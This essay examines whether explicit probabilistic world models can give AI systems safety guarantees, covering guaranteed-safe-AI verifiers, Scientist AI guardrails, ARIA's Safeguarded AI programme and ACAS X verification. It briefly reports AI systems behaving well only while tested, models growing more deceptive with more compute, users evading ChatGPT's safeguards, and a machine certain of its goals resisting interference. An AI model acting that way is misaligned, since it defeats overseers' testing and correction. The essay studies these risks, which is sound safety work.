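# Do explicit probabilistic world models deliver the safety guarantees claimed for them?

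## What is an explicit probabilistic world model?

An explicit probabilistic world model, or explicit model for short, is a mathematical description of some part of the world in which every variable, causal link and probability is written out so that a person can inspect it. A computer can use the model to calculate how likely an unobserved state is, given some observations, and what an action would probably cause. Engineers write such models for aircraft controllers, and scientists write them to simulate epidemics.

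Most current AI systems hold their knowledge in the numerical weights of a neural network rather than in an explicit model. Training adjusts these weights, often billions of them, until the network's outputs fit the data. Nobody wrote the weights, and people find them very hard to interpret. Some researchers would rather build AI, or at least its safety-critical parts, on explicit models. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) ask that a world model predict the consequences of an AI's output in enough detail to express which outcomes are unacceptable.

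### A robot at the roadside

Suppose a delivery robot has to decide whether to cross a road. Its model contains a variable for whether a car is coming. This variable is latent, meaning that the robot cannot observe it directly and has to infer it. Before any sensor reading, the model puts the probability of a car at 0.1. This starting probability is called the prior.

The robot has a sensor. When a car is coming, the sensor detects it 90% of the time; when the road is empty, it gives a false alarm 5% of the time. These figures make up the likelihood, the probability of each reading under each hypothesis about the road. Prior and likelihood together form a generative model. The name comes from the fact that a computer can run it forwards to generate imaginary cases, drawing first "car" or "no car" and then a reading to match. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives the share of each kind of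 case:

| | Sensor gives alarm | Sensor silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car coming | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| No car | 0.045 | 0.855 | 0.90 |

Inference runs the other way, from the reading back to its hidden cause. If the sensor is silent, only the cases in the "silent" column remain possible, and Bayes' rule rescales them so that they sum to one:

P(car | silence) = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.855) ≈ 0.012

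This updated probability is the posterior. Had the sensor given an alarm, the posterior would have been 0.09 / 0.135, or about 0.67.

To calculate the risk of crossing, suppose that crossing in front of a car causes a collision 20% of the time and that crossing an empty road never does. The risk after a silent reading is then 0.2 × 0.0116 ≈ 0.0023, or about one crossing in 430. Without the sensor, the risk would be 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Anyone can check each step, and someone who thinks cars are more common on this road can dispute the 0.1, but checking the arithmetic doesn't establish whether 0.1 was right.

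### The main forms

The robot's model can be written as a Bayesian network. This is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables that depend on it directly, and a table of probabilities for each variable given those that point to it. Here, arrows run from "car" to "sensor reading" and from both "car" and "cross" to "collision". The diagram also represents assumptions by leaving arrows out. No arrow links "sensor reading" to "collision", so once it is known whether a car is coming, the reading doesn't change the probability of a collision. Fog that both blinds the sensor and lengthens braking distances would break that assumption.

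A Markov decision process adds time and choice. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each transition. In the partially observed version, usually shortened to POMDP, the agent receives only observations that depend on the state, as the robot does. It therefore keeps a belief, a probability for every possible state, and revises it after each action and observation. Six, Panse and colleagues (2026), in *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors*, give the standard update:

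new belief(s′) ∝ O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) × old belief(s)

The sum uses the transition probabilities T to carry the old belief forward through action *a*. The factor O then weights each candidate state *s′* by how likely it makes the new observation *o*. If the robot waits and again detects nothing, and no cars arrive or leave in between, the update lowers the probability of a car from 0.012 to about 0.0012. This tenfold reduction also requires the sensor's two errors to be independent, which they would not be if mud on its lens caused both.

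Probabilistic programs are the most flexible of the forms. They are ordinary code with two extra instructions, one that draws a random value and one that fixes a variable to what the agent observed. The robot's model takes a few lines: draw a car with probability 0.1, draw a reading, fix the reading to "silent", and compute the probability of a collision. *Probabilistic Programs of Thought* (2026) explains that this separates modelling from inference. The programmer describes how the data arise, and a general-purpose algorithm infers the unobserved values from the data. The best-known languages include Church, an early one meant for any generative process that a program can describe, and Stan, which *Program Analysis of Probabilistic Programs* (2022) describes as perhaps the most widely used. Since a program can contain loops or a physics engine, it can describe scenes that are too complex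 to draw as a diagram. *Probabilistic Physics Digital Twin for Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) cites work on intuitive physics in which a program samples the uncertain properties of a scene, simulates each version, and combines the outcomes to predict how people will judge the scene.

An active-inference agent, a design with roots in theoretical neuroscience, combines an explicit model with a rule for choosing actions. Its designers also write its goals as probabilities, giving a high prior to the states and observations they want it to reach. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) describes how such an agent ranks its plans by a score called expected free energy. A plan scores worse if it leads to states far from the preferred ones or to states in which observations are unreliable, and better if it is expected to provide information about the model's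 unknown parameters. The roadside robot might therefore edge forward for a clearer view before it commits to a course of action.

*AXIOM* (2025) presents a working agent of this type, which learns simple video games from pixels within 10,000 steps. Its model has separate parts for picking out objects, sorting them into types, representing patterns of motion such as falling or bouncing, and predicting what happens when objects meet. People designed those parts, but AXIOM fills them in from experience and adds components when the existing ones cannot explain what appears on the screen, so an explicit model need not be written entirely by hand.

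### Neural world models

A neural world model is a neural network trained to predict what follows from an action, and it may well be probabilistic too. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) distinguishes models that predict the next observation, such as the next video frame, from models that first compress the history into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and then predict how those numbers change. The robot's latent variable, "car coming", refers to something on the road, whereas the network's latent state is whatever summary proved useful in training. Zhu cautions that the latent state need not correspond one-to-one with the true state of the environment.

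That makes it hard to tell what the summary leaves out. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (*Towards Safe World Models*, 2026) point out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in a variable that determines which action is safe. MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, is a clear example of the kind of design they mean. Its model predicts rewards, values and promising moves, which is enough for planning, but does not reconstruct what the player would see.

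Whether a world model counts as explicit is a matter of degree. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. A trained black-box simulator ranks low. A learned system that generates causal models ranks higher, and people can test the system by checking whether it assigns enough probability to models from the scientific literature. Causal models that human experts have fully audited rank above that, and models with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of physical law rank higher still.

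### Why capable agents have a world model anyway

Many AI systems have no component designed as a world model. Their training rewards good actions, and they map situations directly to actions. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, such systems must still contain a model of the world.

The theorem applies to a world with finitely many states, all reachable from one another. The transition probabilities never change, and the agent can see the current state. Each goal is a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent counts as competent, whatever its training or architecture, if its chance of success on every goal is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance.

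The proof works by offering the agent bets. To find the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*, the investigator sets an either-or goal. The agent may open with one move and then succeed if, over many tries of *a* in *s*, the result is *s′* at most *k* times. Or it may open with a different move and succeed if *s′* comes up more than *k* times. A competent agent tends to open with the move that has the better odds, so the value of *k* at which its choice flips reveals roughly how often it "expects" *s′*. Repeating this for every transition recovers a complete model from the agent's choices alone. If P is a true transition probability and P̂ the recovered one, then

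|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The recovered model gets more accurate as the agent manages longer goals or fails less often. For an agent with δ = 0.1 on goals of up to 101 steps, the error is at most about 0.075 for a transition with probability 0.5. For the robot's collision, which has probability 0.0023, the bound is about 0.007. That is three times the probability, so the agent could satisfy the theorem while treating the collision as impossible. Most of the safety questions concern rare transitions, which Richens and colleagues note that agents need not learn.

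The theorem does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues construct one that acts optimally whatever the transition probabilities are. The competence condition also seems stricter than necessary. In their experiments on a random world of 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, but the recovered model was still accurate on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to agents that choose partly at random, provided that δ is below one half, and to partly observed worlds. The second extension holds only if the goals refer to the true states. If the goals refer to observations instead, an agent in a world where every state looks the same could be optimal without knowing anything about the true states.

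The theorem does not transfer directly to a language model working on the internet, because real environments are not small, fixed and finite. It still suggests that a capable agent will probably have a world model, so the open question is whether anybody can read it. Extraction is of limited help because the investigator must already have a list of states to ask about, and because the theorem shows only that the policy contains the information, not that the agent plans with it. Richens and colleagues also observe that if two variables change in the same time step, the recovered transition probabilities usually cannot show which one influences the other. A Bayesian network has to represent that influence with an arrow in one direction, which may be wrong.

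### Hybrids

An explicit model cannot answer a question about a variable that nobody put in it. One type of hybrid addresses this by having a language model write the explicit model. In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025) built a system that writes a new probabilistic program for every question. Given a short story about a canoe race, for example, the language model translates the stated facts and the question into code, lists the background variables that seem relevant, sketches which depend on which, and writes the full program. Ordinary Bayesian inference then produces the answer. In three experiments, the system's answers matched people's judgements better than the language model's own answers did, though people's judgements can be mistaken.

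Six and colleagues apply the idea to agents. In their method, Pinductor, a language model is given ten recorded episodes of a task and writes a POMDP as code. An algorithm scores how well the code explains the observations, and the language model revises it. On an easy version of Minesweeper, Pinductor earned an average reward of 0.68, against 0.72 for a rival method that could see the hidden states during learning. On a block-stacking task it earned only 0.16, against the rival's 0.35, partly because the recordings didn't determine what the gripper does at the end of the row. When Six and colleagues sent the same request for the block-stacking model fifty times, 36% of the replies were exactly correct. People can read such a program, but which program the language model writes depends partly on chance. A system can hedge against this by keeping several candidates, as the game-playing agent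 in *Language and Experience* (2025) does. It treats each program as a hypothesis about the rules and updates a posterior over the programs as it plays.

In the other type of hybrid, people supply the explicit model and a neural network does the inference. *Simulation-Based Inference* (Deistler, Boelts and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a simulator of a thrown ball, in which wind and measurement error add noise to the distance recorded for each angle. They simulate 1,000 throws and train a network to infer the angle from the distance. For a throw of 13 metres, the network returns a posterior with two peaks, since a low throw and a high one can both land there. This is called amortised inference because the network is trained once and then gives each new answer almost immediately. *BayesFlow 2* (2026), which describes a software package for this method, points out that it needs only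 a model that can generate examples. However, the network's answers are approximations, and Deistler and colleagues warn that results can suffer badly under misspecification, when no setting of the simulator produces data resembling the real data.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest going further by training neural networks to estimate a posterior over whole theories of the world, each written as a readable causal model. People could then examine any theory a network produced, but not the computation that assigned the theory its probability.

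## What safety advantages are claimed, and by whom?

Advocates of explicit models say they could make AI safer in four ways. A system could come with a numerical guarantee about the probability of harm. People could inspect the grounds for its decisions. It could detect when its uncertainty was high and refrain from acting, and it could cope better with situations unlike any in its training data. These claims often appear together, but each can be true without the others. The roadside robot's model would be just as easy to inspect if its designers had set the probability of a car far too low, and a neural network can estimate the chance of rain accurately even when nobody can explain its estimates.

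Most of the arguments come from three groups. The first is Dalrymple and colleagues, a team of 17 that includes the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark. The second works on a research programme led by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who also belongs to the first team. The third works on active inference, largely at VERSES, the company that developed AXIOM.

### A quantitative guarantee

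Dalrymple and colleagues make the most ambitious claim, that an AI system can come with a quantitative guarantee not to cause unacceptable harm. They use the name "guaranteed safe AI" for designs that combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The specification precisely defines which outcomes are unacceptable, or the limit on their probability. The verifier is a procedure that checks whether the system meets the specification according to the world model.

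For the robot, the specification might require a collision probability below one in 1,000 per crossing. After one silent sensor reading, the model's risk estimate is about one in 430, so the verifier rejects the crossing. After a second, the estimate falls to about one in 4,000 and the verifier accepts it. The verifier checks only the proposed crossing, so the component that proposed it can be a neural network that nobody understands.

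The formal definition sets a condition for each component:

- The specification encodes the risks that society is willing to accept, ideally after collective deliberation.
- The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model.
- The world model covers all potential future effects that matter to the specification and, where feasible, errs towards including too many outcomes rather than too few.

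The strongest guarantee is a formal proof that the system will never violate the specification. Weaker guarantees give an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of that bound that becomes exact only as computing time grows without limit. The verifier derives all of these from the world model. The verifier can calculate whether the robot is safe in the model, but not whether the model omits something relevant, such as fog.

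Much therefore depends on the quality of the world model. In full, the ranking by Dalrymple and colleagues runs from 0 to 5:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world lie hidden in the training data and the system's design |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A learned system that generates causal models, which people test against models from the scientific literature |
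| 3 | One or more causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of physical law |
| 5 | None; the system must meet its specification in every possible world |

A high level doesn't mean an approach is likely to succeed. A system can also mix levels, for example with a rigorous model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

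Dalrymple and colleagues argue for this approach by pointing to the limits of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got round its safety precautions within a day. They also imagine a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in. Its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, but that may change if other drivers learn to cut in front of such cars. A more capable system might recognise that it is being tested and behave well only during the test. They cite bridge building as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. However, bridge builders could measure their materials and loads, whereas nobody has a comparable theory of how people or economies will respond to a powerful AI.

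Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model. They reply that a model can represent its own uncertainty, and that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. They also argue that an AI can only carry out an elaborate and dangerous plan if the world is predictable enough for such plans to work, in which case an accurate model must be possible. This last argument shows at most that an accurate model could exist, not that people could understand it, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and interpretable. They propose listing a range of possible behaviours for each person and having the verifier check the system against all of them, although fewer useful actions will pass as the range widens.

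In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) offer a different kind of guarantee, based on a proposed system called Scientist AI that would explain the world and answer questions but have no goals of its own. Its world model generates causal theories that might account for the data. A neural network, the "inference machine", then estimates the probability of any answer to any question by averaging over those theories. Bengio and colleagues want scientists to use the system for research, including research on how to build more capable AI safely. It could also serve as a guardrail that blocks another AI's proposed action when the estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold. In the short term, they plan to build the guardrail by adapting an existing frontier model. In the long term, they plan to train a system from scratch so that it does not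 inherit a tendency to imitate people.

In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues claim a guarantee that the network's answers approach the correct probabilities as computing power increases. They contrast this with current systems, citing experiments in which models trained with more computing power were more prone to deception. But any real system has finite computing power, and they acknowledge that training can miss a good theory. They also note that researchers have so far tried the proposal's inference methods only on short theories in narrow domains. They make their case without equations, though Bengio has separately published theorems that bound the probability of harm under stated assumptions.

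### Auditability by people

Dalrymple and colleagues treat auditing mainly as a matter of public oversight. In other safety-critical industries, developers must list the assumptions behind a claim that a system is safe enough, and regulators can dispute them. They argue that an explicit specification and world model would allow the same for AI. This could also help rivals who distrust one another, since they could each check a proof themselves, much as parties to nuclear treaties verify each other's compliance.

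They also argue that a world model should be easier to read than the AI that acts on it, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. They concede that whether this holds in other domains is an empirical question.

Active-inference researchers make stronger claims. Friston, Ramstead and colleagues (2022), in *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*, write that people could query such a system directly and examine its inferences "forensically", which would help them find and measure its biases. Albarracin, Hipólito and colleagues (2023), in *Designing explainable artificial intelligence with active inference*, call interpretability and auditability the main advantage of generative models over black boxes, because the model's factors are explicitly labelled and a person can see from its structure what each one contributes. They also suggest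 that committing to a generative model "dissolves the explainability problem". Both papers list VERSES as an affiliation for every author, so these are partly a company's claims about its own approach.

Albarracin and colleagues also want the system to explain itself. In their proposed design, one layer of the model chooses actions, a second treats the first layer's conclusions as data and directs attention, and a third tracks where attention is directed. A large language model could then turn the model's contents into ordinary sentences. The paper reports no test of this design. The language model is itself a black box, so readers would have no assurance that its fluent explanation matched what the explicit model had computed. An auditor could avoid that problem by reading the explicit model directly, but Albarracin and colleagues expect the auditor to be "fluent in the operation of such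 models".

Friston and colleagues are more cautious about what an audit could achieve. They warn that discriminatory data will produce a biased system whatever the technology, and that no purely technical measure can resolve this.

### Calibrated caution

Bengio and colleagues argue that considering several explanations at once makes a system cautious. Suppose the robot's data fit two theories equally well. Under one, the road is closed today and crossing is harmless. Under the other, traffic is running and crossing carries a 2% risk of collision. If each theory has a posterior probability of one half, the averaged risk is 1%, and a guardrail with a threshold of 0.1% blocks the crossing. Ordinary training doesn't push a neural network to keep both theories, since either fits the data, so the network may learn only the harmless one and estimate the risk as zero.

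The same reasoning applies to instructions. If an instruction has several plausible readings and an action would be dangerous under one of them, the guardrail can block the action even when the correct reading is uncertain.

The system's caution depends on the weight it gives to the alarming theory. If that theory had a posterior of 1% instead of 50%, the averaged risk would be 0.02% and the robot would cross. Bengio and colleagues favour a prior that falls exponentially with the length of a theory's description. Usually each additional bit halves the prior, so a theory that takes ten more bits to state starts with about a thousandth of the weight. A correct theory of a hazard with a complicated cause therefore starts with less weight than simpler theories, and only data can make up the difference.

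Calibration alone would not make a system honest. Bengio and colleagues point out that an AI can predict very accurately what people would write, including falsehoods. They want Scientist AI to treat a person's assertion as an observation and its truth as a latent variable.

Friston and colleagues make a similar claim based on how active-inference agents work. The parts of such an agent exchange probabilities rather than single values, so each belief comes with a measure of confidence, and the agent looks for information where its confidence is low. They say that users of non-probabilistic systems, by contrast, cannot know how confident the system is. But they acknowledge that to calculate an exact belief about one variable, the agent must sum over all the others, which is usually intractable. In practice the agent has to use approximate inference, so its stated confidence is only as good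 as the approximation.

Russell's argument concerns uncertainty about goals rather than facts. He argues that a machine has a reason to defer to people if it is unsure what they want, because their corrections carry information about their wishes. If it were certain of its objective, it would have no reason to let anyone interfere. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a formal version called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a game in which a person and an AI receive the same reward but only the person knows what earns it. The AI therefore has to learn from the person's feedback to do well. It must also assume something about how people's behaviour reflects their preferences, and Dalrymple and colleagues warn that many methods for learning preferences are highly sensitive to such assumptions. The off-switch game is a related model of when a machine would let a person turn it off.

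### Reliability in new situations

Many machine-learning methods give confident wrong answers in unfamiliar situations. Bengio and colleagues argue that a world model can help because it is often much simpler than the skill of using it. The rules of Go fit on a page of code, but playing well takes a large neural network. DeepMind's AlphaGo became better than any human by training on games it generated from the rules, which gave it more varied experience than human games could. A good model of traffic could likewise generate rare accidents for a driving system to train on, and self-driving car developers already do this.

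But the rules of Go are known and complete. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that model-based methods are the best available in games and simulations where people supply the model, but have generally done less well where the system must learn it. They also describe how a system that optimises against a slightly wrong model can find "false treasures", strategies that succeed only in the model. Training on invented accidents has the same weakness, because a hazard missing from the model will also be missing from the training data.

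Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitoring the system in use for signs that its world model is inaccurate and, if any appear, switching to a simpler backup that can bring the system to a safe state. Their approach therefore does not rely on the system performing well in unfamiliar conditions. For example, if monitoring detects that a car's model no longer fits the road, the car can pull over safely, even though it does not complete its trip.

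VERSES makes the broadest claims about reliability. In *VERSES Technologies provides Q4 corporate update* (TipRanks), the company's founder, Gabriel René, promised agents "more reliable and more efficient" than existing ones and described deep learning and reinforcement learning as unreliable. VERSES (2025) said in a newsletter that AXIOM "learns, reasons, and adapts more naturally and efficiently". AXIOM learns simple video games quickly, but this does not show that it would be reliable in situations that matter for safety. VERSES (2026) announced on 18 June that it was discontinuing its AI operations, which doesn't settle whether its methods work.

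### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest public attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) with a budget of £59 million. Dalrymple was its first director. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus for deploying powerful AI only through "gatekeepers", frameworks that verify an AI's proposals before they take effect. The programme included separate strands for building modelling and verification tools, developing AI systems that could use them, and applying the results in areas such as supply chains.

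In November 2025 ARIA dropped the strand that was to develop AI systems. Dalrymple explained why in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Over the previous year, every frontier model had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the abilities the programme needed would soon arrive without its help, and that he would probably have chosen none of the teams applying for the next phase. ARIA said its conviction in the programme's vision was "unchanged".

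In a second change, in 2026, ARIA cancelled a further planned round of funding for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical equipment or operations, in favour of cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the applications were meant to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service. ARIA says this plan assumed that the riskiest AI might not become openly available, which rapid progress had proved wrong. Existing projects would run to their scheduled end. Dalrymple moved to an advisory role, and Nora Ammann, another co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, became director.

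Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, that the £18 million intended for machine learning would go to the tools instead. She thought timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow was less likely than before, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient, starting with secure software. The precedent was HACMS, an American defence programme whose formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers, even on a helicopter with a crew. Proofs had always become too laborious as systems grew, but AI could now do much of the work.

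None of these reasons is a finding that explicit models fail. The new thesis still calls for mathematical models of power grids, medical devices and epidemics, and for those models to include kinds of uncertainty that nobody can assign a probability to. It also keeps the proposal to check during use whether observations match the model.

The change affects what the programme is likely to show by the time it ends in late 2027. Software needs a much smaller world model than a household robot does. In Dalrymple and colleagues' discussion of translating code from one programming language to another, the world model consists of limits on the program's inputs and a description of what an attacker can do. Success with software would provide little evidence about guarantees for a system that works among people. Even for software, Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will come to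 depend on the specifications and assumptions behind them, which people will still have to audit.

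## How does a world model yield a guarantee, and what is the guarantee about?

When a verifier proves that a violation is unlikely enough, it proves a theorem about the world model. Whether the theorem also holds in the world depends on how closely the model matches the world, which the proof cannot establish.

### From a model to a certificate

Suppose the roadside robot crosses the road in two stages, first to the middle and then to the far side. Its designers write a Markov decision process with four states: kerb, middle, far side and collision. Leaving the kerb leads to a collision with probability 0.0001 and otherwise takes the robot to the middle. From there, each step leads to a collision with probability 0.0003, leaves the robot in the middle with probability 0.1, and otherwise takes it to the far side. The specification requires the probability of a collision within three steps to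 be below 0.001.

The verifier works backwards from the end. Let Vₖ(s) be the probability of a collision within *k* steps, starting from state *s*. It is always 1 for the collision state. With no steps left, it is 0 for every other state. For longer periods,

Vₖ(s) = Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) × Vₖ₋₁(s′)

where T gives the transition probabilities and *a* is the action that the robot takes in state *s*. With one step left, the risk from the middle is 0.0003. With two steps left it is 0.0003 + 0.1 × 0.0003 = 0.00033, because the robot may get stuck and face the traffic again. From the kerb, with three steps left, the risk is 0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.00033 ≈ 0.00043, or about one in 2,300. The robot meets its specification.

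This calculation requires the verifier to know what the robot will do in each state. If a neural network chooses the actions and nobody can predict its choices, the verifier can instead assume the robot takes the riskiest available action at every step. The result is an upper limit on the risk, whatever the network does.

The verifier can also issue a certificate that lets other people check the result. One kind lists a number W(s) for each state s. W must be 1 for a collision, and for every other state it must be at least as large as Σ T(s, a, s′) × W(s′). Any list that meets these conditions gives an upper bound on the probability of a collision from each state, over any number of steps. For the robot, W can be 0.00045 for the kerb, 0.00034 for the middle and 0 for the far side. The sum for the middle is 0.0003 + 0.1 × 0.00034 = 0.000334, which is below 0.00034, and the sum for the kerb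 is about 0.00044, which is below 0.00045. Checking the list takes two lines of arithmetic, however long the verifier took to find it. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise point out that a program for checking formal proofs needs only a few hundred lines of code, so people who understand the checker can rely on a proof without understanding the proof itself.

In the formal definition, the guarantee is about how a policy (a rule for choosing actions) performs in a world model. The world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. A specification takes a policy and a world model and returns a number between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the number falls within a permitted range. None of these functions takes the real world as an input. The guarantees that researchers have computed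 are also about a model. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) calculates the risk of collision when neural networks advise pilots, and states that its guarantees rest on its own probabilistic model of how the aircraft move.

### What carries over to the world

Extending the guarantee from the model to the world requires knowing how wrong the model can be. One measure of error is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the model puts the probability of a collision at 0.0003, the true probability is 0.0013, and every other outcome is slightly less likely than the model predicts, the distance is 0.001. Suppose the distance between the model's predictions and the truth is at most ε for every state and action.

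Now imagine running the model and the world side by side from the same starting point. If two distributions are within ε of each other, there is a way to draw one outcome from each so that the two outcomes match with probability at least 1 − ε. The two runs therefore match for all *n* steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. As long as they match, a violation in the world is also a violation in the model. If they part, the worst assumption is that a violation follows. This gives

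P(violation in the world) ≤ P(violation in the model) + 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

The added term grows quickly with the number of steps:

| Steps | ε = 0.001 | ε = one in a million | ε = one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.00000001 |
| 100 | 0.095 | 0.0001 | 0.0000001 |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |

Suppose a verifier certifies a risk of one in a million over 1,000 steps. If the model may be off by 0.001 at each step, the bound on real-world risk is 63%, nearly all of it from model error. For model error to add no more than another one in a million, it must be at most about one in a billion per step.

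The bound describes the worst case, in which all of the misplaced probability falls on disasters. If a model misjudges only how often the robot's wheels get stuck, its estimate of the risk may be close to the true risk. Designers can therefore obtain a tighter bound if they know where their model is weak, but they can't learn that from a general assurance that the model is 99.9% accurate.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simpler version of this calculation in a footnote. If a system provably satisfies its specification over *n* steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, the system should satisfy the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This matches the formula above when the model's own figure is zero. The example shows how a guarantee can account for doubts about the model, but the guaranteed probability falls towards zero as *n* grows.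 The calculation also requires ε to limit the chance of an error at each step given that the model has been right so far, which is a stronger assumption than the footnote's wording suggests. If ε limits only the overall chance of an error at each step, the guaranteed probability is just 1 − nε, which reaches zero at 1,000 steps when ε = 0.001.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe mode. Shorter periods are easier to verify, and with ε = 0.001 each ten-step period adds only about 0.01 to the bound. But over a hundred such periods, or 1,000 steps, the added risk still compounds to the same 0.63. Renewal reduces the total only if the check between periods can detect that the model has failed in time to prevent harm.

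### Models that allow for more than one possibility

Designers can avoid estimating the model's error by using a sound overapproximation, which is a model that permits everything the real system can do and usually some things it cannot. The verifier looks for the worst case among the permitted behaviours. If that case satisfies the specification, so does the real system, and the bound needs no ε.

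The simplest way to do this is to replace a probability with an interval. Suppose the designers know only that the robot's risk of collision per crossing is between 0.0001 and 0.0005. Over 1,000 crossings, the risk of at least one collision is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 9.5% at the lower end and 39% at the upper end. The verifier can guarantee that the risk is no more than about 39%. This guarantee holds if the interval is correct, but it doesn't help an operator who needs a risk below 1%. For that, the upper limit would have to be about 0.00001 per crossing, a fiftieth of the present one.

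A model can also list possible outcomes without assigning them probabilities, which computer scientists call nondeterminism. The robot's model might allow for an approaching driver to brake, hold speed or accelerate, and the verifier would approve a crossing only if it was safe in all three cases. Dalrymple and colleagues propose treating human behaviour this way. This protects against wrong estimates of how often drivers accelerate, but it also makes the robot wait for a driver who might accelerate, even if only one in a million would.

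Overapproximation still requires knowledge of the world. A range of braking distances taken from dry roads will not cover ice. The designers have to be sure that the model leaves out nothing that matters, even though they no longer have to state how accurate it is. It is easier to be sure of this for a machine whose movements obey known physical limits than for a person or an economy.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

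The best worked example is ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration developed to prevent aircraft from colliding. It is the last layer of protection after flight planning and air traffic control. When another aircraft comes too close, ACAS X advises the pilot to change or limit the rate of climb or descent. Its predecessor, TCAS, uses a large set of hand-written rules. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) reports that engineers found it hard to reduce TCAS's unnecessary alerts, because any change to the rules could affect the risk of collision in ways that were difficult to predict.

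The designers of ACAS X instead wrote an explicit model, a Markov decision process with probabilities for how each aircraft may climb, descend or turn. The model attaches a large penalty to a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically, and a small penalty to each alert. A computer works backwards through the model, as in the robot's calculation, but picks the best action at every step and stores the scores in a table. In flight, ACAS X looks up the current situation and interpolates between the nearest entries. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that, on large sets of simulated encounters, ACAS X made near mid-air collisions 17% to 54% less likely than TCAS did. In September 2018 the aviation standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS.

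The optimisation finds advice that is good according to the model, so checking the advice against the same model can reveal only some kinds of mistake. In *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, von Essen and Giannakopoulou applied probabilistic verification to the ACAS X approach. Such an analysis can show how often undesirable events occur in the probabilistic model, but it shares many of the model's assumptions, along with errors from dividing continuous motion into a grid.

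Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, therefore built a second, independent model. The aircraft in this model move continuously, and the pilot's response is nondeterministic, meaning that after a delay the pilot may accelerate at any rate that complies with the advice. For each piece of advice, they worked out a "safe region" of positions and speeds from which following that advice cannot lead to a near mid-air collision. They used theorem-proving software to show that no near mid-air collision can occur if ACAS X gives advice only within the matching safe region. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) puts the human work on the original proof at hundreds of hours and presents a method that derives such regions automatically.

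The theorem assumes that the sensors measure everything perfectly, neither aircraft turns, the other aircraft keeps a constant vertical speed, and the pilot reacts in time and with enough force. Under these assumptions, Jeannin and colleagues compared the safe regions with the advice at all 648.6 billion points in the table. With a reaction time of three seconds, the advice failed the test at 15.2 billion points, or 2.3%, where some other available advice would have passed. At each of the remaining points, either the advice passed or no available advice did.

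In one of these cases, the pilot's aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute. Another aircraft is 1,200 feet above it and 4,000 feet ahead, descending at the same rate. If both kept going, they would cross altitudes well before they met and be about 1,000 feet apart vertically when they did. ACAS X advises the pilot not to climb. The pilot levels off at once, and when the two aircraft meet about 20 seconds later, they are within 67 feet of the same altitude. Jeannin and colleagues traced the problem largely to inaccurate estimates of horizontal timing in the table, and the development team began to improve them.

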